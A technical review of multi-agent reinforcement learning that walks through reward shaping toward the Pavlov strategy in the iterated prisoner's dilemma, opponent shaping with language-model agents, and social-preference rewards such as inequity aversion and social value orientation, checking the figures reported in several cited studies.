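An agent that remembers one round has two choices in each of four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies that don't randomise. Babes and colleagues paired each with a copy of itself and checked whether it was subgame perfect, meaning a best response after every history, including those it would never produce. Exploring agents eventually visit every state, and a Q-learner takes its highest-rated action in each, so a strategy that prescribes a mistake in even one state won't last.

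Tit for tat fails this check. Suppose both agents play tit for tat, and one has just cooperated while its partner defected. The agent now defects while its partner cooperates, and they swap roles each round after that. The agent gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 21.1 at γ = 0.9. If it ignored the defection and cooperated from then on, it would get 30.

Three strategies pass, the same three as in Barfuss and Meylahn's study: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Once agents explore, two Pavlov players earn far more than two players using either of the other strategies. If each player makes an unintended move in 5% of rounds, two Pavlov players average about 2.73 each, compared with 1.15 for two grim trigger players and 1.10 for two players who always defect.

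Pavlov isn't stable in every prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects against another Pavlov player gains one point now (4 rather than 3) and loses two points in the next round, when both defect and get 1 rather than 3. Defecting is therefore a mistake only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition that γ must exceed the gain from defecting divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If the lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the gain and the later loss would both be 2, so no γ below 1 would be high enough. Babes and colleagues note that agents would then have to remember two rounds.

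### Turning Pavlov's values into potentials

The potential of each state is what an agent would earn from there if both players used Pavlov. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, there are only two values:

- After matching moves, both players cooperate from then on, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
- After a mismatch, both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

Mutual defection has the same high potential as mutual cooperation, because Pavlov players leave it immediately.

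Suppose both players have just cooperated and the partner is about to cooperate again. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 from the environment and 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 from shaping, for a total of 0. If it defects, it gets 4 from the environment and 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −4.8 from shaping, for a total of −0.8. With shaping, the immediate reward for cooperating is therefore 0.8 points higher than for defecting, instead of 1 point lower.

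Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting still earns more in the long run. Over an infinite run that starts from mutual cooperation, the shaping rewards add up to −30 whatever the agent does, as the invariance proof implies. The total return is therefore 30 − 30 = 0 for always cooperating and 40 − 30 = 10 for always defecting. The defector loses 0.8 in the first round but gets 4 + 0.9 × 28 − 28 = 1.2 in every later one. A Q-learner needs many rounds to discover this, and until then it is biased toward cooperation.

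In the experiment, Babes and colleagues put the potentials into the learner's initial Q-table instead of giving these bonuses each round. The two methods have the same effect.

### What the experiment found

The researchers ran each pairing 1,000 times for 40,000 rounds and averaged the tested agent's reward over the last 5,000 rounds of each run. All learners used γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The learning rate was 0.01 for the tested learners and 0.02 for the Q-learner they had to lead. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of these averages.

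| Tested agent | Leading a Q-learner | Following a partner that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100, 0.105, 0.110 | 3.000, 3.000, 3.000 |
| Tit for tat | 2.926, 2.930, 2.933 | 3.000, 3.000, 3.000 |
| Plain Q-learner | 1.507, 2.781, 2.923 | 3.963, 3.965, 3.967 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.253, 2.786, 2.811 | 3.963, 3.965, 3.967 |

Shaping did no lasting harm to the learner's ability to follow. By the end of the runs against a constant cooperator, the shaped and plain learners had the same scores to three decimal places.

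When the partner was also learning, shaping made poor outcomes less likely, but there is no evidence in the data that it improved a typical run. The lower quartile of average reward was 1.507 for plain learners and 2.253 for shaped learners. The medians were almost identical, and the upper quartile was 0.112 lower with shaping. Babes and colleagues describe the shaped learner's reward as "around 3 for all percentiles", although its lower quartile was well below 3.

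The shaped learner's upper quartile is probably lower than the plain learner's because of how Pavlov responds to accidental moves. A score of 3.965 against a constant cooperator implies that the learners cooperated by accident in about 3.5% of rounds, somewhat less than the 5% that ε = 0.1 should produce. Two Pavlov players who slip that often average 2.80, because each slip usually leads to a round of mutual defection. The shaped learner's median and upper quartile are both close to 2.80. The best plain learners scored more, so they and their partners presumably punished slips less often.

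Babes and colleagues included always-cooperate and tit for tat because a designer can accidentally produce them with careless shaping rewards meant to encourage cooperation or retaliation. A large enough bonus for every act of cooperation makes an agent cooperate whatever its partner does. This agent fails as a leader because the Q-learner learns to exploit it, and as a follower because it settles for 3 against a constant cooperator when it could get 4. A large enough bonus for copying the partner's last move produces tit for tat, which leads very well but also settles for 3 when it should follow.

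Neither bonus has the potential-based form, so the agent keeps its bias however long it learns. The bias from Pavlov's potentials can fade when it doesn't earn the agent more reward. This makes the shaped learner more flexible, but tit for tat was a better leader at all three quartiles. A designer who is sure that the partner will adapt, and only wants cooperation, would do better with tit for tat.

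### Pavlov's pattern or high expectations

The shaped learner's table started at 28 and 30, and the plain learner's started at 0. The tables therefore differed in their overall level and in how they ranked the states, and either difference could have helped.

The level matters when both agents are defecting, which is worth 10 if it continues forever. A learner that starts at 0 raises its estimate for defecting, so it has little reason to try anything else. If an optimistic learner starts at 30, its estimate for defecting falls and it soon tries cooperating.

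Bertrand and colleagues prove that high starting values can be enough to produce cooperation when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Both players use the same Q-table and begin by always defecting. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until it is below their estimate for cooperating, and then both switch. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Then their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls too, and they arrive at Pavlov. This requires starting values that are high enough in the right states but not too high in others. A small learning rate and little exploration make it more likely. The shared table also matters because it lets both players switch to cooperation together. If only one switched, it would get 0 and might well switch back.

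The ranking of the states matters when the partner cooperates. If every entry started at 30, the first update after mutual cooperation would have a target of 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31 for defecting and 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating, so the learner would start to favour defection. Pavlov's potentials make a mismatch worth 2 points less, which lowers the target for defecting by 1.8, to 29.2, below the target for cooperating.

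Babes and colleagues report no third group of learners that started at 30 everywhere, so their results don't show how much Pavlov's pattern and optimism each contributed.

### Who adapts to whom

A shaped learner leads only while it still behaves roughly like Pavlov, so its partner has to learn to cooperate in that time. Against a Pavlov player at γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 to the partner, more than the 25.8 from always defecting, which yields 4 and 1 in alternate rounds. Once the partner cooperates, the shaped learner's high estimates are roughly right, and neither agent has a reason to change.

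If the partner learns too slowly, however, it looks like a fixed opponent to the shaped learner, which adapts to the partner's current behavior and becomes a follower. In the experiment, the partner's learning rate was twice the shaped learner's. When an estimate moves toward a fixed target, 100 updates leave 37% of the original gap at a rate of 0.01, but only 13% at 0.02. Babes and colleagues say that success seems sensitive to the learning rates, and consider this unavoidable for an agent that both leads and follows. They give results for only one pair of rates, so it is unclear how much faster the partner has to be.

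The limiting case is an agent that plays Pavlov and never learns. No partner could learn too slowly for it, but it would exploit a constant cooperator only by accident. It would cooperate until it chose the wrong move by mistake, then defect until it made another mistake, so it would average about 3.5 rather than nearly 4.

Research on other games also suggests that a slow learner can gain from a fast one. In the Bach or Stravinsky example above, the player who learned three times as fast gave up its favourite concert. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), agents repeatedly choose routes through a network, and an agent does best with a learning rate of about 0.01 if all the others use 0.6. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found that pricing agents with higher learning rates tended to benefit their opponents more.

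*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) shows one reason for this in a pricing game with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, where the best learning rate isn't always the highest. Each firm gains by cutting its price whatever the other does, but it gains more if its rival has already cut. A firm that learns quickly therefore speeds up its rival's price cuts as well, and both lose the profits they would have made in the meantime.

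The length of the run matters too. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, let pairs of Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma for 200 million rounds without reducing their exploration. Such learners never settle permanently, so the researchers measured how much time they spent in each strategy. They used ten sets of starting values, one of which came from Pavlov. The starting values made no lasting difference when the learning and exploration rates were high enough, but their effect could persist through all 200 million rounds when the rates were low. The 2008 experiment used learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 to 0.2 that Meylahn and Schäfer used in their main simulations so that agents would forget their starting values. It is therefore plausible that a head start still mattered after only 40,000 rounds.

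Meylahn and Schäfer's work also raises doubt about how long the cooperation would last. To predict which equilibrium dominates in the long run, they compare the smallest gap, in any state, between an agent's estimates for its two actions. A run of chance rewards can reverse a small gap more easily, so the equilibrium whose smallest gap is larger should dominate. With the payoffs that Babes and colleagues used, γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the smallest gap is 0.8 under Pavlov (30 against 29.2) and 1 under always defect (10 against 9). Always defect should therefore dominate, and exploration strengthens this prediction. With these payoffs, no γ below 1 reverses it.

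The rule is a heuristic, and Meylahn and Schäfer tested it only up to a discount factor of 0.85. But it predicted their simulations well, with scores between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5. Some of the cooperation in the 2008 experiment might have disappeared if the agents had played for much longer.

### Finding an ally in the Lemonade Stand Game

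Babes and colleagues thought that a shaped learner could also guide a pair of players to a particular equilibrium in chicken and in Bach or Stravinsky. They mention further experiments that suggest it can, but don't report the results. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) applied social reward shaping to a three-player game.

In the Lemonade Stand Game, each of three players chooses one of twelve positions around an island every day for 100 days. The players can't communicate. A player's payoff is the distance to the nearest stand in one direction plus the distance to the nearest stand in the other. The three payoffs always add up to 24, so an equal share is 8. If two players set up directly opposite each other, the third gets 6 wherever it goes and the other two share 18. Two players can reach this arrangement if one, the leader,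 stays where it is and the other, the follower, moves opposite it.

The researchers' program, TeamUP, uses each player's recent moves to classify the player as staying put, following a particular opponent, or doing neither. These labels make up its state. It chooses between staying put and following one of the other two, and learns how they tend to respond. With so few states and actions, it can learn something useful within 100 days.

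TeamUP's potentials tell it which alliances to hope for. Each is the value of receiving a certain reward every day forever:

- 12 a day in states where another player is following TeamUP
- 6 a day in states where the other two have allied without it
- 8 a day in all other states

With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the potentials would be 120, 60 and 80. They are optimistic because the game's highest payoff is 12 and two allies average 9.

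Munoz de Cote and colleagues reran the game's first tournament with TeamUP added. TeamUP came first with an average of 8.58. EA², the same researchers' winning entry in the original tournament, came second with 8.46. The researchers left out one original entrant because its program would have needed several weeks of computation.

The result doesn't show how much the shaping contributed to TeamUP's lead of 0.12, because the researchers report no run of TeamUP without shaping. TeamUP also differed from its rivals in how it classified players and how it planned ahead, and either difference could explain the lead.

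In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader that brings about mutual cooperation can raise the pair's total from 2 to 6. The total in the Lemonade Stand Game, however, is fixed, so whatever the allies gain comes from the third player.

### Opponent shaping

An agent can also learn to lead without any artificial reward, through what researchers call opponent shaping. The agent's moves help determine which rewards its partner gets, and so influence what the partner learns. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, describe earlier methods that calculate how the agent's behaviour will affect the partner's next learning step. Some of these require the agent to know how its partner learns.

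Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a method that needs only the moves. They trained pairs of agents built on a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play repeated games. In each trial, a pair played five episodes of 20 rounds. One agent, the ordinary learner, updated after every episode to increase its reward per episode. The other, the shaper, saw a count of all earlier outcomes in the trial and updated only after the trial ended, to increase its total reward over all 100 rounds. A shaper can therefore benefit from a move that lowers its reward in the first episode if that move changes how its partner plays in the fifth.

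The stag hunt shows how this can help both players. Each got 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter 0. With two ordinary learners, nine of ten runs ended with both hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper and an ordinary learner, all five runs ended with both hunting stag, and each player averaged 3.96. Both outcomes are equilibria of the game, so the shaper changed which one the pair reached.

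In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Babes and colleagues used, the shaper learned to exploit its partner. Two ordinary learners defected and scored 1 each, whereas the shaper averaged 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often while its partner kept cooperating. Babes and colleagues had thought it infeasible to score reliably above 3 against a Q-learner, because a Q-learner won't keep cooperating indefinitely with a player that exploits it. The language model's partner, however, was still being exploited when training ended. The partner could have scored at least 1 by defecting, so this wasn't an equilibrium, and longer training might have undone it.

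The shaper was usually the slower learner here as well. Its learning rate was a tenth of its partner's in the prisoner's dilemma and about a seventeenth in the stag hunt, and it updated once for every five of its partner's updates. Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the rate mainly to make training more stable, and they didn't test how it affected the shaper's ability to lead. A lower rate doesn't seem essential, because in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the shaper had the higher learning rate and still won almost every round.

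A shaper's objective determines what it leads its partner to do. To get mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for that outcome from 3 to 6 and changed nothing else. All runs then reached mutual cooperation. The ordinary learner's average reward was 2.86, and the shaper's was 5.88, including the bonus. Because the shaper gets the bonus only when both agents cooperate, it still has a reason to defect if its partner does.

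When the shaper received the sum of both players' rewards, which is a social weight of w = 1, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. This happened because the summed reward makes cooperating the shaper's best choice in any single round, whatever its partner does. Against a cooperator, the shaper gets 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4 for cooperating, because its partner's 4 points count as its own, and 2 for defecting. The partner then does best by defecting.

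Over many rounds, a shaper with this objective could still have a reason to punish a defecting partner. Defecting against a defector lowers the pair's total by 2 points a round, but if the partner learns to cooperate as a result, the total rises by 2 points in every later round. The partner would have to learn quickly for the gains to exceed the losses within a trial of 100 rounds, and it updates only between episodes. With the pair's total as its objective, the shaper was willing to accept a reward of 0 for itself, and its partner had no reason to change.

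## Rewards that depend on what others receive

The language-model shaper that received the pair's total reward kept cooperating while its partner defected, because the added reward had changed which action was best for it. The pair's total is one of several rewards that depend on what other agents receive. These differ in what they reward, and they can lead to opposite outcomes in the same payoff table.

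### The main forms

The agent's reward U_i = R_i + wR_j counts both players equally when the social weight w is 1. When w = −1, the agent gets a relative reward, R_i − R_j, so it gains as much from lowering its partner's reward by a point as from raising its own by a point. In larger groups, designers often give every agent the average of all the rewards. With two players, this average is half the w = 1 reward, so it leads to the same choices.

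Inequity aversion penalises gaps between rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it from a model of human behaviour that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. For two players the formula is:

U_i = R_i − a · max(R_j − R_i, 0) − b · max(R_i − R_j, 0)

The agent loses *a* for each point it is behind the other agent and *b* for each point it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues liken the two penalties to envy and guilt. In a larger group, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties.

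Social value orientation gives the agent a target for the ratio of the others' rewards to its own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the ratio as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / the agent's own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if all get the same, and 90° if the agent gets nothing. The agent's reward is U_i = R_i − k · |θ* − θ|, where θ* is its target angle and k sets the size of the penalty. A target of 75° means the agent prefers the others to get, on average, 3.7 times what it gets. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains that psychologists, who invented the concept, also apply it to competitive people, who try to maximise their lead over others.

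A difference reward rewards agent i for its contribution to the group. It equals G − G₋ᵢ, where G is the group's result and G₋ᵢ is the result the group would have had without the agent. A two-player game needs both players, so the designer instead calculates G₋ᵢ as the result if the agent had made some default move. The agent's actions don't affect G₋ᵢ, so the difference reward ranks them exactly as G does. Subtracting G₋ᵢ removes what the others would have produced anyway, which makes it easier for the agent to learn the value of its own action.

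The table applies each form to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. It gives the agent's reward in each of the four outcomes and the equilibria of a single round if both players receive the same kind of reward. The penalties for inequity are a = 1 and b = 0.5. The social value orientation has a target of 45° and a penalty of 2 for missing it by 45°. The difference reward uses defection as the default move.

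| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both defect |
| Social weight, w = 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Both cooperate |
| Group average | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| Relative reward | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | Both defect |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |
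| Social value orientation | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Difference reward | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Both cooperate |

Rewards based on the group's total make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. The two fairness rewards turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual defection gives both players the same payoff, so neither fairness reward penalises it, and if both players start out defecting, neither has a reason to switch alone. Under relative reward, players have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because neither player is ahead in either case.

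### How these rewards change the game

Potential-based shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s0) whatever the agent does, but the total from rewards based on the partner's payoff depends on the agent's behaviour, so these rewards can change its best response. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, they add 30 to the agent's total if both players always cooperate, 10 if both always defect, and nothing if the agent always defects against a partner who always cooperates.

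McKee and colleagues describe this with two terms from social psychology. The environment supplies the "given matrix", and each player's preferences turn it into an "effective matrix". Agents learn to play the effective game, and its equilibria may not be equilibria of the given game, so designers who use such rewards can't rely on the proofs for potential-based shaping. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines two kinds of social preference, points out that only a small class of shaped rewards provably preserves the original objective. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, designers want to change the original equilibrium, because both players defect in it.

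These rewards also differ in the information they need. A social weight or a relative reward requires the partner's payoff, while a group average requires only the total. Social value orientation requires the others' average. Inequity aversion requires each agent's reward separately, because an agent may be ahead of some and behind others. A difference reward doesn't require individual payoffs, but it does require an estimate of what would have happened without the agent, which usually takes a model of the environment.

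A training program can often supply the other agents' rewards, even if the agents won't have access to them after training. But Hughes and colleagues also let their agents observe everyone's recent rewards at every step, so the trained agents depend on this information too.

### A social weight in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the good outcome is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is getting there. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked how much it helps to give one or both players a prosocial reward. Call the payoff h if both hunt and m if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager gets c. They require h > c ≥ m > g. An agent that puts weight α on its partner's reward and 1 − α on its own should hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above

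p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

The threshold falls as α rises. In the earlier example, with h = 2, m = c = 1 and g = −2, the selfish agent's threshold of 3/4 drops to 3/8 at α = 0.5, or w = 1. Since w = α/(1 − α), the threshold here is 0.75/(1 + w). The prosocial agent is more willing to hunt because its reward includes the partner's payoff, which is −2 instead of 2 if the partner hunts and the agent forages.

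Suppose again that both players' starting beliefs are random. If both are selfish, they both forage immediately, and so forever, from 9/16 (56%) of starting points. This share falls to 28% if one player has w = 1, and to 14% if both do. The share from which both hunt immediately is 6%, 16% and 39% in the same three cases. The remaining starting points can lead to either outcome.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of the hunting equilibrium grows with either player's prosociality, and that hunting becomes the best choice whatever the partner does once α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), which corresponds to w = (m − g)/(c − m). In the textbook stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, this is w = 2. At that weight, a lone hunter's total reward is 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, equal to the 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 it would receive if both foraged. Above that weight, mutual foraging is no longer an equilibrium. In Peysakhovich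 and Lerer's example, c equals m, so a finite social weight can shrink the basin of mutual foraging but cannot eliminate it.

The theorem also holds for symmetric games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a stag hunt and the only pure equilibria are those where both players choose the same action.

One prosocial agent can help because the players agree on which equilibrium is better. Its partner sees it hunt more often, and hunting soon becomes the partner's best choice even on purely selfish grounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with learners that use policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of keeping a table of values. They compared w = 0 with w = 1 for different values of g. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both so, although neither guaranteed that the pair would hunt.

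### More players and longer games

The benefit of making one agent prosocial depended on who played with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. Each outer agent plays only with the centre, so it faces the same situation as the selfish partner in a two-player game. When all five agents were connected, one prosocial agent had little influence. With g = −2, hunting is worthwhile for a selfish agent only if at least three of its four neighbours hunt, so one reliable hunter is not enough.

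In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Any effort that all five share is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is for all to choose 5. Even when all five agents were prosocial, each receiving half its own reward plus half the group's average, they coordinated poorly, including when A was high.

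An extra unit of effort helps only if all four of the others exceed the agent's current effort. With A = 3, a selfish agent should add the unit if the chance of this is above 1/3. For a prosocial agent the threshold is 1/5, because half its reward is the group's average, which spreads its cost over all five agents. If the others choose at random, the chance is 48% for the first unit, just under 20% for the second, and less than 0.1% for the fifth. Both kinds of agent should therefore stop at an effort of 1. The prosocial reward lowers the threshold, but the chance falls much faster as effort rises.

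Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games in which hunting takes a series of moves. Three used a 5-by-5 grid with two agents:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant gives 1 point, and the stag gives 5 points to each agent if both step on it together. An agent that steps on it alone loses points. The stag moves toward whichever agent is closer.
- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. If the agents wait until it matures, picking it gives 2 points to both.
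- In Escalation, the agents earn 1 point each whenever they step onto a marked square together. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.

A fourth game was a version of the video game Pong with the same structure as Escalation, and the agents learned it from the screen image. Social rewards generally improved coordination in all four games, but making only one agent prosocial made a clear difference in Harvest and little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents moving at random often come across mature plants, so if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent that the stag is chasing tends to step on it alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they almost never reached it together by accident and so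 had almost no experience of the reward for coordinating.

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge three drawbacks of making an agent prosocial. First, a partner may exploit the agent if all or part of the game is a social dilemma. Second, the partner's rewards add noise. If they vary as much as the agent's own and the agent hardly influences them, setting w = 1 doubles the variance of the reward the agent learns from and slows learning. Third, if the partner doesn't adapt, the agent does better by being selfish, because a prosocial agent would keep hunting alone. They tested only weights up to w = 1 because an agent that cares almost only about its partner may learn behaviour that is bad both for itself and for the pair. At w = 1 or below, an agent gives up its own reward only when its partner gains at least as much.

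### Envy and guilt in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion in two five-player games, each lasting many steps. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody leaves it to clean a polluted river, and every player would rather stay and pick apples while others clean. In their Harvest, which is not the same game as Peysakhovich and Lerer's, apples grow back faster near other apples. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of producing an apple if three or more grow nearby, a 0.5% chance if only one does, and no chance if none do. If players pick every apple, they get more at first but no apples grow back. An apple is worth 1 point in both games, and a player can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

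Players collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would make no sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. Of the penalty sizes they tried, a = 5 and b = 0.05 gave the strongest results.

Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. Guilt, the penalty for being ahead, worked well in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled on having two of them clean regularly. It helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy, the penalty for being behind, did not help in Cleanup but helped a lot in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents was envious. With a = 5 and four other players, each point of another player's lead lowers an envious agent's reward by 1.25 points. Fining a player lowers the envious agent's reward by 1 point and wipes out most leads, so the agent learns to fine players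 that pick too many apples, and those players learn to pick fewer.

The two penalties have opposite weaknesses. Guilty agents cooperate without fines, but Hughes and colleagues found that they were easy to exploit and that guilt worked only when nearly all of the group was guilty. This fits the payoff table above, in which guilt has no effect among defectors. A single envious agent can discipline the others, but the group loses a great deal of reward to fines. Envy also doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive, which is presumably why it failed in Cleanup.

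Inequity aversion worked partly by changing the equilibria and partly by giving agents earlier feedback. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The harm from overharvesting arrives hundreds of steps later, so a learner has trouble connecting it to what it did. A penalty for getting ahead of the others, or a fine from an envious neighbour, arrives soon enough to solve this problem, as an ordinary shaping reward does.

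### Do mixed populations do better?

Hughes and colleagues' results raised the question of whether everyone in a group should have the same preferences. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode of Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which a patch of apples never regrows once players have eaten its last apple. In twelve populations per game, all agents had the same target angle of 0° (selfish), 45° (equal shares) or 90° (altruistic). In another 80, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total return of a group, with an equality score in brackets, where 1 means all agents received the same return.

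| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Agents with a target of equal shares did hardly better than selfish agents. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so a group meets the 45° target whether its members all get little or all get a lot. For the same reason, mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. McKee and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty by testing it on altruistic populations, which may have put the other populations at a disadvantage.

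Altruistic populations earned much more, but a few agents received most of the reward. Most of the altruists specialised in helping and a few in collecting the rewards, because some agents still have to eat the apples even when every agent wants the others to have them.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, the median agent's return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the high returns of the mixed 75° groups in Cleanup could come from the average target rather than the variety. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference to the total return. Among mixed populations with a high average target in HarvestPatch, more variety was associated with slightly higher median returns (p = 0.03). The corresponding effect in Cleanup was not significant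 (p = 0.30). The evidence therefore supports strong but not total concern for others better than it supports diversity itself.

### Social preferences during training only

An agent with a permanent social reward remains exploitable. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) used social rewards only during training, then tested the agents in the original game.

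At the start of each training episode, a program divided the agents into random teams and drew random weights for how much of each teammate's reward an agent would receive. For example, an agent might get two thirds of its own reward and one third of its partner's (w = 0.5). An agent could also be on its own and receive only its own reward. Agents saw the weights with random errors added, and the size of the errors differed between agents. An agent that can't be sure whether its partner shares its interests has to judge from how the partner behaves, and Baker expected this to teach reciprocity.

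The first test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an average of ten rounds per episode. Each agent received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 4 and a lone cooperator received −2. Over ten runs, selfish agents learned to defect. Agents trained with random social rewards learned to cooperate with each other, and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They did this in the original game, after the social rewards had been removed. Reciprocity is an equilibrium of that game if the game is likely enough to continue, so training had selected an existing equilibrium, whereas a permanent social weight would have changed the game.

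Reciprocity required uncertainty about the weights. It never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it for certain. If both agents saw the same weights with the same errors, they learned to defect. If their errors differed but were of the same typical size, they cooperated, but often with defectors too. Giving each agent a 10% chance of playing as an older version of itself, so that the others met more varied behaviour, also helped.

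Baker's results were weaker in harder settings. When three agents took turns to play and could watch each other, they learned to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others, but far from reliably. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for two of three agents, two usually allied and kept the third from the food. A single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. These alliances took millions of episodes to form and controlled the food less consistently than pairs that Baker had assigned to fixed teams. In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's agents reached returns comparable to those in earlier work, but uncertainty about the weights made no difference.

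Cooperation within a pair can also harm others outside it, as in the Lemonade Stand Game. In Oasis this was unavoidable because food was scarce.

### Unequal players

Most of this work gave all agents the same abilities and payoffs, so that a gap in rewards was good evidence that somebody had behaved selfishly. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, examined what happens when the players are unequal. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player has a previous conviction and serves five more years in every outcome:

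| Years in prison, as negative rewards | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first player cooperates, the second is still 5 points behind when it also cooperates, but only 2 behind when it defects. With a = 1, cooperating is then worth −6 − 5 = −11 to the second player and defecting is worth −5 − 2 = −7, so its gain from defecting has grown from 1 point to 4. With b = 0.5, the first player's guilt makes it cooperate whatever the second does. The only equilibrium is therefore for the first to cooperate and the second to defect, even though neither player caused the initial inequality by behaving unfairly.

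Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's reward on its own scale, from the worst it can get to the best. Under mutual cooperation both players then score 0.67, so there is no gap between them, while a lone defector scores 1 and the other player scores 0. Because these scores are smaller than the original rewards, b has to be larger. In this example, it must be above 1 for mutual cooperation to become an equilibrium.

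In longer games, the agents don't know the best and worst possible rewards, so the method uses the highest and lowest running totals each agent has had so far. An agent's score can therefore change when only its history has changed. Demir and colleagues also hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard, and replace everyone's rewards with feedback that an agent can observe locally. They report that cooperation among unequal agents emerged faster than with earlier methods, and that local feedback worked about as well as full information.

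A designer must also decide how much weight to give others. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) takes this weight from human data. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe option and a gamble that affects both, and the one that chooses receives a penalty for its partner's shortfall. The fitted weight is 1.118, and the experimental design compares it with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The agents see only the current options and whose turn it is, so they can't respond to their partner's earlier choices. This set-up can therefore test how guilt changes a single decision, but not which equilibrium two agents would reach.

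### Moral rewards for language models

Researchers now use similar rewards to fine-tune language models, which already have habits from earlier training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, 2024), a model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies and learning opponents, and received a reward calculated from a moral principle. A utilitarian reward counts both players' payoffs, with a social weight of 1. A deontological reward depends on whether the agent followed a rule, such as not defecting against a player who has just cooperated. This rule depends on the other player's moves, not their payoff.

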